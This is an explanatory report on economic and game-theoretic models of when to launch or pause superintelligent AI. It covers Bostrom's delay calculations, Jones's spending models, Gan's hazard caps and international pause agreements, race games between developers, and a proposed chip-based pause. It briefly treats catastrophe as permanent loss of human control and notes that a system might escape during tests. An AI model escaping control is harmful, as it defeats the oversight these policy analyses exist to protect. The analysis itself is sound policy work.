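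He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching brings an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years and never launching brings 40, so launching is better if

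x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If success raised remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If it also made each of those years twice as good, the limit would be 1 − 40/120, or about 67%. The 97% limit therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption about how long people would live.

The rule uses expected years of life, so it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 97% of people. It would approve those certain deaths if each survivor gained 1,400 years, because 0.03 × 1,400 = 42, which is more than 40. Few people would accept that trade. In later versions of the model, Bostrom uses a figure from health economics to give extra years less weight for people who already have many. That change alone lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%.

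### Choosing a launch date

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's next model assumes that the risk of catastrophe, p, falls by the same percentage every year. Let r be the corresponding continuous rate, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400).

If everyone waits a year, the risk falls by about rp. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. The year of ordinary life also has a small value, equal to m₁ when 1,400 years count as 1. Waiting therefore pays as long as rp + m₁ is greater than m₀(1 − p), or

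p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The best policy is to wait until the risk falls to this level and then launch. The formula gives the following delays, in years.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14 | 18 | 14 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
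| Launch once the risk is below | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3% | 1% |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 90% a year, a short wait removes most of it, and there is little reason to wait longer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point. Meanwhile, an average person's 2.5% chance of dying that year would reduce their chance of surviving to a successful launch by 1.25 percentage points (2.5% × 50%). Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still fast enough to outweigh the deaths during the wait.

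Other assumptions change the delay less. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay shrinks to 6.7 years, since an impatient person does not want to postpone the better life.

### A short pause before deployment

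Safety research may speed up once superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test and adjust that system and use it in their own work. Until then, they can study only weaker systems. Bostrom therefore assumes very fast safety progress for weeks or months after the system is ready, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and very slow progress after that.

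Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready. It falls at a rate of 90% a year for six months, reaching about 6%, and then at 10% a year. At the faster rate, researchers should keep waiting until the risk is 1%, so they should wait the full six months. At the slower rate, they should launch once the risk is below 19%, which it already is. The best pause is therefore as long as the period of rapid progress.

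In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In some scenarios, it is worth speeding up the earlier research so that the period of rapid safety progress begins sooner. But the scenarios assume that safety research will progress rapidly once the capability exists, and nobody has yet studied a superintelligence to check this.

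He also considers a developer who doesn't know the risk when the system is ready. The risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. The chance of failing a safety test equals the true risk, so one pass would lower the average to about 20% and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. As in the earlier examples of waiting for information, the tests are useful only if the developer acts on the results.

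### The deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. This is an upper limit on the lives lost by delaying a successful launch for a year, because even a superintelligence could not get treatments to everyone at once. Bostrom expects that clinical trials and the need to expand production would slow the benefits of AI just short of superintelligence.

The 62 million are about 0.8% of the world's 8.2 billion people. If only deaths matter, a one-year delay is therefore worthwhile when it lowers the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

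Bostrom's model requires a larger reduction because it uses a death rate of 2.5% a year. He derives this rate from an average of 40 remaining years of life by assuming that a person's chance of dying stays constant, but for most people it is low now and higher later. With the current death rate of 0.8% and safety progress of 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, rather than 19%. The correction matters most for short delays, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

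People who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose from an early launch of advanced AI and may not live to see a late one, while a young and healthy person could reasonably prefer to wait much longer. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually shorten the best delay.

### Future generations and other ways to live longer

The model counts only effects on people alive now, and Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In his 2003 paper on delays in technology, he found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delays lower the risk of extinction.

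Suppose extinction would also destroy a future worth ten times as much as the 1,400-year lives of everyone now alive, and that waiting does not endanger this future. With safety progress of 10% a year, an immediate launch is best only if the risk is below about 2%, compared with 19% when this future is not counted. People now alive may also want humanity to continue, so part of this loss could count even in a model restricted to their interests. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people care about their grandchildren and young people about their grandparents. This reasoning does not apply to people who care about generations that none of their relatives will meet.

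Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, counts only humanity's survival. Its main input is the background hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that humanity goes extinct from causes other than the AI, given that it has survived so far. Binder multiplies the probability that humanity survives until the launch by the probability that the launch then goes well. Waiting raises this product until the annual percentage growth in the chance of a good launch falls to the annual background hazard.

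If the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%. That wait is worthwhile if the background hazard is below about 2.5% a year. With a hazard of 1% a year, the best delay is about 8 years. With a hazard of 0.1%, it is 29 years, by which time the launch risk is just under 1%. For the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, Bostrom's model gives a delay of eight months, because it counts each person's death and not only the end of humanity.

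Ordinary medicine might also extend life. If people could expect to live another 200 years without superintelligence, the launch-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 86%, and at 700 years it would fall to 50%. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer delay, even before the treatment is available. He imagines a therapy, available in five years, that would cut age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years would then involve less risk of death than waiting ten years does today. He tests the effect of such a breakthrough but does not estimate its probability, which could change the recommended delay by decades.

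No one has measured the starting risk, the rate of safety progress or the lifespan that superintelligence would make possible. With safety progress of 10% a year, raising the starting risk from 20% to 50% lengthens the best delay from eight months to more than nine years. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He adds that a pause could come too early and use up people's willingness to pause later, push research into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. Computing power could also accumulate during the pause and make AI progress dangerously fast once it ended.

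### Weighing growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper; revised version in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024) compares the risk of extinction from AI with gains in income. In its first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a person's yearly consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the technology.

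As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and a year of life is worth more. Society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times people's consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. With a risk aversion of 1, this happens only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, the value Weitzman used for climate change, society should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

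If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and with a risk aversion of 1, the model recommends no use of AI instead of 40 years. Jones says that he made up both risks for illustration.

His second model has a one-time risk at launch, as in Bostrom's launch-or-never choice. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting if the yearly death rate stays at 1% and if it halves to 0.5%.

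| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If risk aversion is 2 or more, consumption can raise the value of a year of life only up to a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Even unlimited consumption then justifies little risk of extinction. The value of longer lives has no such ceiling, and longer lives offset the risk of extinction directly, because both affect a person's chance of being alive. This is also why Bostrom's estimates of acceptable risk are so high.

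Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With unlimited consumption and a risk aversion of 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI does not affect death rates. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations also live longer. Whether AI would extend life matters more here than how rich it would make people.

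Both models leave out that safety research could lower the risk during a delay, so a government can use them to decide how much danger to accept but not how long to wait. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, adds safety spending and assumes that development continues. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

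How much a country should spend depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In the main example, Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years, which spending could lower to 0.5% at most. Spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the starting risk is only 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. If the money is about one-fifth as effective, the best policy is to spend nothing.

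Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. On average, the best amount to spend on safety was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, mainly because the risk was small or hard to reduce. These results depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so they don't give the probability that safety spending is worthwhile.

### Danger from having a model and from building the next one

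In Bostrom's timing model, almost all the danger from AI comes at the launch. The danger may instead build up over months, as developers operate one model and train the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides this danger into state hazard, which comes from operating a model of a given capability, and step hazard, which comes from advancing to a stronger one. Bostrom made this distinction in a 2014 book. A 2026 paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly separates risk that accumulates with time from risk that accumulates with progress.

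Suppose the models in use carry a state hazard of 0.5% a month, and the advances to top human level add a total step hazard of 8%. If development takes 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 18 × 0.5% + 8% = 17%. If it takes 30 months, the cumulative hazard is 23%. The corresponding probabilities of catastrophe are about 16% and 21%, because a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). Going slower therefore increases the danger unless people use the extra time to make the models safer.

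This calculation assumes that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, slowing down can help even if safety research yields no discoveries. A full pause temporarily removes the step hazard but not the state hazard of existing models.

### Promising a limit on danger and a limit on delay

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested four ways to slow the leading American developers:

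- They could stop improving their models for a time and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- They could reserve minimum shares of it for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%.
- They could do AI research only with older models, for example ones that are nine months behind.
- They could have to keep their existential risk below a limit set by regulators and checked by outside assessors, such as 1% per company per month.

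Gan studied whether a regulator can promise a cap on the monthly hazard, like the last of these, together with a cap on delay. The second cap represents the time before a rival catches up. The unknown in his model is the productivity of safety research, meaning how much protection a given amount of research provides. (Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits deal with a different unknown, which is what the firm knows about the technology's dangers.)

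His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning permanent loss of human control over AI. About three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months. The developer initially uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% to make models more capable and 5% for safety. Its computing power doubles every six months.

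The most important inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured them. They include the 18 months, the 75%, and the estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up and that strict safety rules would lower the risk to about 40%. Gan treated those rules as a 12-month pause at the start and worked out how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to lower the risk that much. At this "fitted" productivity, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan wrote the working paper alone. He used an AI system to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and he checked its output himself.

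The regulator in the scenario promises a hazard of at most 4.9% a month across three companies and a delay of at most 12 months for every milestone. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times this cap, so research would have to halve the hazard almost six times. With all computing power spent on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the research takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value (17.2/30), no policy can keep both promises.

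This calculation leaves no computing power for developing the final model, so 0.57 is the lowest possible requirement. Gan also constructed a policy that works at 0.69 or above. Under this policy, the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original development path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. It uses the rest for safety and serves no customers until development ends at month 30.

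If the regulator can rule out low productivity, a shorter version works and loses fewer services over the five years Gan measures. The risks in the table apply if productivity is exactly the lowest the regulator must allow for.

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for (1 = fitted) | Can it promise both? | Time spent only on safety | Services lost over five years | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
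| Below 0.57 | No | – | – | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Not known | – | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 12 months | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes | 7.5 months | 4.1% | 8% |

The low risk comes mainly from the large amount of safety research, because a developer that stayed exactly at the monthly cap for 30 months would reach a 77% risk of catastrophe. A regulator that cares about total risk would have to limit both the total and the monthly risk.

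Other estimates of the danger are much lower than 75%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10% and one group of forecasters that estimated 25%, although these estimates cover longer periods. Lowering the full-speed risk does not change his productivity thresholds, because he lowers the cap with it. If the cap stayed at 4.9% a month and the full-speed risk were 25%, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35. The thresholds therefore depend on both how dangerous AI is and how strict a promise the regulator makes.

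### When slowing down makes matters worse

If safety research yields nothing, some of the proposed rules increase the risk. The scenario's minimum shares of computing power leave 7.7% for making models more capable and lengthen the 18 months to 30. The developer then spends longer operating dangerous models without learning how to make them safer, which raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring developers to do research with older models raises the risk by 16.8 points, because most of the resulting delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

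A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research yields nothing. The early models are not very dangerous, and the developer has more computing power when it resumes, so it spends less time with the dangerous models that come later. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. The benefit of the early pause would shrink or disappear if faster progress afterwards made each step more dangerous, which is the worry about letting computing power accumulate during a pause.

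If safety research is useful, Gan's timing rule resembles Binder's. A pause is worthwhile if a month of research prevents more hazard than a month of waiting adds. The hazard prevented is the share of later hazard that the research removes, multiplied by the cumulative hazard still to come. The hazard added is the current model's monthly state hazard. At the start of the scenario, a month of research at the usual level prevents about 0.119 of cumulative hazard, while waiting adds 0.002. Towards the end, the current model is dangerous and little hazard remains to be prevented, so a pause that begins after about month 16 increases the risk.

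Gan's result seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to pause late. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the beginning, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. A later pause becomes clearly better only if safety research is more productive with stronger models and earlier discoveries lose their usefulness. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best pause starts at month 9 and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The results conflict partly because Gan's scenario begins with AI that can already do all software engineering, and partly because researchers in Bostrom's main model can study the finished system without adding any danger. When Bostrom supposes instead that the death rate doubles once the system exists, the best pauses become shorter.

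### What the recommended delay depends on

The largest unknown in all these models is how quickly safety work lowers the risk. This rate determines the launch dates in Bostrom's and Binder's models, the spending in Jones's, and whether the regulator in Gan's can keep its promises. Researchers can test whether a safety method developed on one AI model still works on a stronger one, which would show how quickly safety knowledge goes out of date. Using the results to estimate how much safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe is harder, because there is no record of such catastrophes to compare them with. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that safety researchers can achieve much more with current AI models than with those of a few years ago, but Gan points out that a regulator cannot get a number from this.

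The best time to pause also depends on two unknowns: whether safety research speeds up once the final system exists, and how dangerous it is to keep that system running while researchers study it. A late pause would be more attractive if they could study the system in secure isolation, but the pause should come earlier if the system might escape during the tests.

The starting risk matters too, but people who agree on it can still choose very different delays. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance of human extinction by 2100. If that is the risk of an immediate launch, launching at once is best in Bostrom's simple timing model unless safety work can cut the risk by more than about 54% a year. With the same starting risk, a cut of 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1%, Binder's model gives a delay of 11 years. Most of the difference comes from whether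 the aim is to save as many years of life as possible for people now alive or to make humanity's survival as likely as possible, a choice that safety research cannot settle.

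## Does delay keep its value when rivals may not wait?

Most models of waiting, including Dixit and Pindyck's, assume that the decision-maker can keep a choice open as long as it likes. But companies in several countries are developing advanced AI, and any of them could take an irreversible step while the others wait. A developer that waits may then lose the benefits to a rival. If the harm from that step would fall on everyone, waiting doesn't protect the developer either.

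In the two-period example, pausing was worth 60 because the government could drop a harmful technology. If a rival were certain to release the technology first and take all the gains, pausing would be worth −48, the expected harm.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers can each release the same technology now or wait. The technology is safe with probability 0.6 and harmful with probability 0.4. A safe technology gives a developer 100 if it releases alone, or each developer 50 if both release. A harmful one gives each developer -120, whether one or both release it. If both wait, they learn which kind it is and release it together only if it is safe. The table shows one developer's expected payoff.

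| | Rival waits | Rival commits |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 | −48 |
| Commit | 12 | −18 |

Both developers prefer that both wait. If a developer expects its rival to wait, it should wait too, because waiting yields 30 and committing yields 12. If it expects the rival to commit, it should also commit, because committing yields −18 and waiting yields −48. Waiting is better only if the chance that the rival will commit is below 37.5%. Two developers who distrust each other can therefore both commit and end up with −18.

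A larger prize makes the problem harder. If a safe technology brought 200 instead of 100, joint waiting would be worth 60 to each developer, but committing alone would be worth 72. Each would then commit even if it were sure that the other would wait. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust is enough when the prize is 100, but here the developers also need a way to punish or prevent a breach of their agreement to wait.

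Some developers describe their position as like the first game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

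### The "suicide region"

In 2025 David Tan, a finance researcher, argued that the prospect of a shared catastrophe, however large, does not deter a race. The current version of his paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can.

Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and D the loss to each player if it is not. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other expects −(1 − π)D, because it also suffers the loss if AGI is unsafe. The loss term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a player compares them, and deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π.

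With I = 10, π = 0.6 and D = 120, a player will deploy once AGI is worth about 17, but expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than (10 + 0.4 × 120)/0.6, or about 97. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because players in it deploy despite expecting a loss. Raising D to 1,200 leaves the lower value at about 17 but raises the upper one to about 817, so a worse disaster widens the region.

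Tan also concludes that "warning shots" (disasters short of an existential one) will not deter the race, because the winner would still take everything. In his formula, a warning that raised people's estimate of D would change nothing. A warning that halved their estimate of π to 0.3 would raise the deployment threshold from 17 to 33, but only because the prize would be less likely.

Tan proposes imposing an extra liability only on the player who deploys unsafe AGI, so that it does not cancel out. He finds that the liability must be at least 2D for deployment to wait until the gains exceed both players' expected losses. In the example, a liability of 240 raises the threshold from 17 to 177. A liability of 120 would raise it to only 97, which covers the deployer's expected loss but not its rival's.

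Nobody could collect a penalty after an existential catastrophe, so players would have to deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan accepts that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive, but that a smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat.

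### Does the catastrophe really cancel out?

Tan's result depends on comparing deployment with losing to a rival who deploys. In the game above, if the rival commits, committing is better than waiting by 30. This gap stays the same even if each developer loses 1,200 in the disaster. But if the rival waits, a disaster of that size lowers the value of committing from 12 to −420, while waiting is still worth 30. With a disaster that large, waiting is better unless the developer is at least 94% sure that its rival will commit. A larger disaster therefore does deter developers who think their rival might wait.

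Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches a similar conclusion, that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that they describe the situation before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival will continue by default. They therefore disagree about whether a rival would continue whatever the other did, which depends on the particular companies and governments and cannot be worked out algebraically.

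The cancellation also assumes that a second release adds no danger. That is reasonable if both developers have the same technology, but two AI systems could fail for different reasons. Suppose each system in the game has its own independent 0.4 chance of causing the disaster. If both developers commit, the chance of disaster is 64%, and each expects 0.36 × 50 − 0.64 × 120, or about −59. A developer that waits while its rival commits expects −48, so it should now wait even if it is certain its rival won't.

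Tan assumes that the loss is the same whoever causes it, a limitation he acknowledges. If lawsuits or sanctions made a disaster 30 worse for the developer that caused it than for its rival, the deployment threshold in his example would rise from 17 to 37. Beliefs about safety can have the opposite effect. A player who thinks its own system has a 0.6 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.5 gains 0.1 × 120 = 12 by going first. This exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the player would deploy AGI of any value. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster.

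The assumption that the winner takes everything may also be wrong. With the original numbers, if the loser were guaranteed about 45% of the gains, neither player would deploy earlier than is best for the two together. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, finds that many firms share the market for today's models. Tan's claim is about AGI that could dominate every field, so present market shares are weak evidence against it. But a government that treats the race as winner-takes-all is relying on a forecast, and the argument for speed depends heavily on that forecast.

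### When can firms sustain restraint?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) treat restraint as a choice firms make when dividing limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first but leaves less for safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends a larger share of them on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

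They also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, as with the two developers who each end up with −18. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. They propose changing the market, for example through mergers, limits on resources, or a cautious public developer, and find that each can help in some circumstances. However, mergers also concentrate economic power.

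In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on what firms can see and believe about each other. Two firms develop a technology at the same speed until they decide to stop. The danger comes from advancing the technology, not using it, so the danger ends once both have stopped. A firm that is level with its rival wants to continue as long as the percentage growth in its profits from continuing exceeds the hazard.

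In one example, taking a year as the unit of time, better technology raises profits at a rate of 30% a year, and winning customers from the rival adds another 50%. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 40%. If firms could not take customers from each other, they would stop after about one year, when the hazard reached 30% and the cumulative chance of disaster was 22%. Competing firms may continue for about three and a half years, until the hazard reaches 80% and the cumulative chance of disaster is 78%. The inputs are illustrative, but the example shows how much of the danger could come from rivalry alone.

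The firms stop at that point because each can see what the other does. A firm that stops knows its rival will notice and then want to stop as well. Likewise, in the game with two developers, a developer that could see its rival waiting would wait too.

If the news travels slowly, however, a firm that stops first falls behind and stays exposed to the danger until its rival finds out. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster detection rules this out, but it also tempts each firm to let the other stop first.

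Trust matters separately from detection. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm might face a rival that would never stop. In a version of the model where both firms should stop at once, low trust always leads to disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms might stop immediately or race forever, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make an early stop harder, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

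These results probably make restraint look easier than it is, because a firm in the model can never restart after stopping, whereas a real developer could resume in secret. In a laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended on what their opponent did and on whether they were behind. That fits the concern about distrust, but the finding came from exploratory analysis of a short race, and the risks fell on individual players rather than on everyone.

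### Why an agreement to pause gets harder to keep

Between countries, a secret restart is the main problem. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends his earlier model of risk limits and deadlines to a leading country and a follower six months behind it. About 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up quickly at first, then slows as the gap closes because it has less to copy and must rely on its own slower research. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, which is how long the leader can pause alone without being overtaken.

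A pause of that length could still be useful. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe in this scenario is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, and a joint one lowers it to 27%. But these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first completes its most advanced system, for example because that country can then defend against the other's. If both instead continue until each has completed its own, the risk is 79% even with a joint pause of 24 months. Rules that slow the leader late in development, such as a monthly risk limit, can also increase global risk by letting the follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous.

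A joint pause can last longer because neither country advances, but each could still gain by secretly breaking it. Gan assumes that keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it if the other does not respond in time. If monitors find the breach in time, the other country restarts and the race resumes. A secret advance is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%, because at 32% its expected value is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

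In the scenario, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A country that breaks the agreement after two years has 16 times as much as it had at the start, so it can close the same gap sooner. The other side then has less time to respond, and monitors have to find a breach faster to keep the chance of timely discovery at 32%.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time in which monitors must find a breach |
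|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 18 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. In the example, the fastest monitoring worth paying for finds a breach in 18 months on average, so the agreement can last until month 18.9. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, it can last until month 25.5. Without that commitment, halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.

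Gan invented the payoffs and the monitoring costs, so the dates only illustrate how the limit works. They also depend on the assumption that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains much less by cheating. Even so, a pause meant to last for years needs some way to stop the response time from shrinking.

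### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that would limit the growth of computing power for training. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making "inference-only" chips, which could run existing models efficiently but would lack operations needed for training. Using them to train a new frontier model would therefore be impractical. Manufacturers could also restrict the chips to approved models.

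Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen wrote in Mint that some of the new chips could have an approved model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, built into their circuits. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposed such a design to save energy. Existing training chips would stay in use under supervision until the new ones replaced them. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more if both the United States and China took part.

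They rely on the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and it depends on one German firm for mirrors. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips, and one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. Cheating on the necessary scale would also be hard to hide. Fithian estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

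*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds that chips already sold are considerably harder to track than new production. Fithian answers that purchases and tax records would reveal most of them, but he says the tools for checking how owners use them need more work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could start a slowdown without such tools by placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies.

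Better training methods may limit how long the pause can last. Suppose the number of chips needed to train a model like Astra halves every year. After ten years, about 100 chips could do what 100,000 do now, and inspectors could easily miss them. If the number halves only every three years, a cheater would still need about 10,000. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post by researchers who study verification, suggests that any policy may fail once training runs become small enough. This matters most for secretly matching today's capabilities, since going well beyond them would take more chips.

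Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* also objects that arms control has a poor record, since four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which began with five recognised nuclear powers. This shows that countries can acquire weapons despite a treaty, but not how many would have done so without it. With AI, however, a single breach by a leading country could be enough to end the pause.

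The cost is uncertain too. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 3% and Intel's by 6% in a day when AI executives called for slower development in September 2026. Analysts told the newspaper that growth would not slow by much because developers could continue to sell access to current models. But they were discussing a pause in model development, which costs less than redesigning the chip industry. Ten years is also longer than Bostrom recommends waiting in most of his scenarios. Eichengreen and his co-authors add that the developers of approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulate them.

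When the pause ends, there should be fewer training chips than when it began. This reduces the danger that accumulated computing power will cause a sudden jump in AI progress, and it would slow the clock in Gan's model. But a country that had hidden chips or could restart its factories faster would have a head start. Before pausing, governments would therefore need to agree on how to resume. Otherwise, the last years of the pause could become a race to prepare for its end.

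### "Others will do it anyway"

A developer might argue against waiting alone on the grounds that others will release the technology anyway. This is a good argument if others really will release it, the harm would be the same without the developer's own release, and going first brings a large advantage. If any of these conditions fails, the developer may still have reason to wait. Its own system might add a separate danger, its rival might respond to a visible pause, or it might have a long enough lead to use the time for safety work, as in Gan's scenario.

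The argument does not apply to waiting together, because an agreement would change what the others do. In the first game, two developers who each believe the other will commit both commit and get −18, and each other's choice then seems to confirm the belief. Reliable verification could lead both to wait and get 30 each, so each could gain as long as verification reduced its payoff by less than 48. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification also has to make cheating unprofitable.

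A government can start building the ability to verify a pause before it knows whether a pause would be worthwhile. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the downsides. They still recommend developing verification technology now, because a later agreement may be impossible without preparation.

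## How have AI developers and governments chosen between release and pause?

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed or stopped part of their work without waiting for rivals to do the same. Neither had a reliable estimate of the chance that going ahead would end in catastrophe. Their published reasons show what they relied on instead and what had to happen before each delay ended.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

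OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level requires. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High, the level below Critical.

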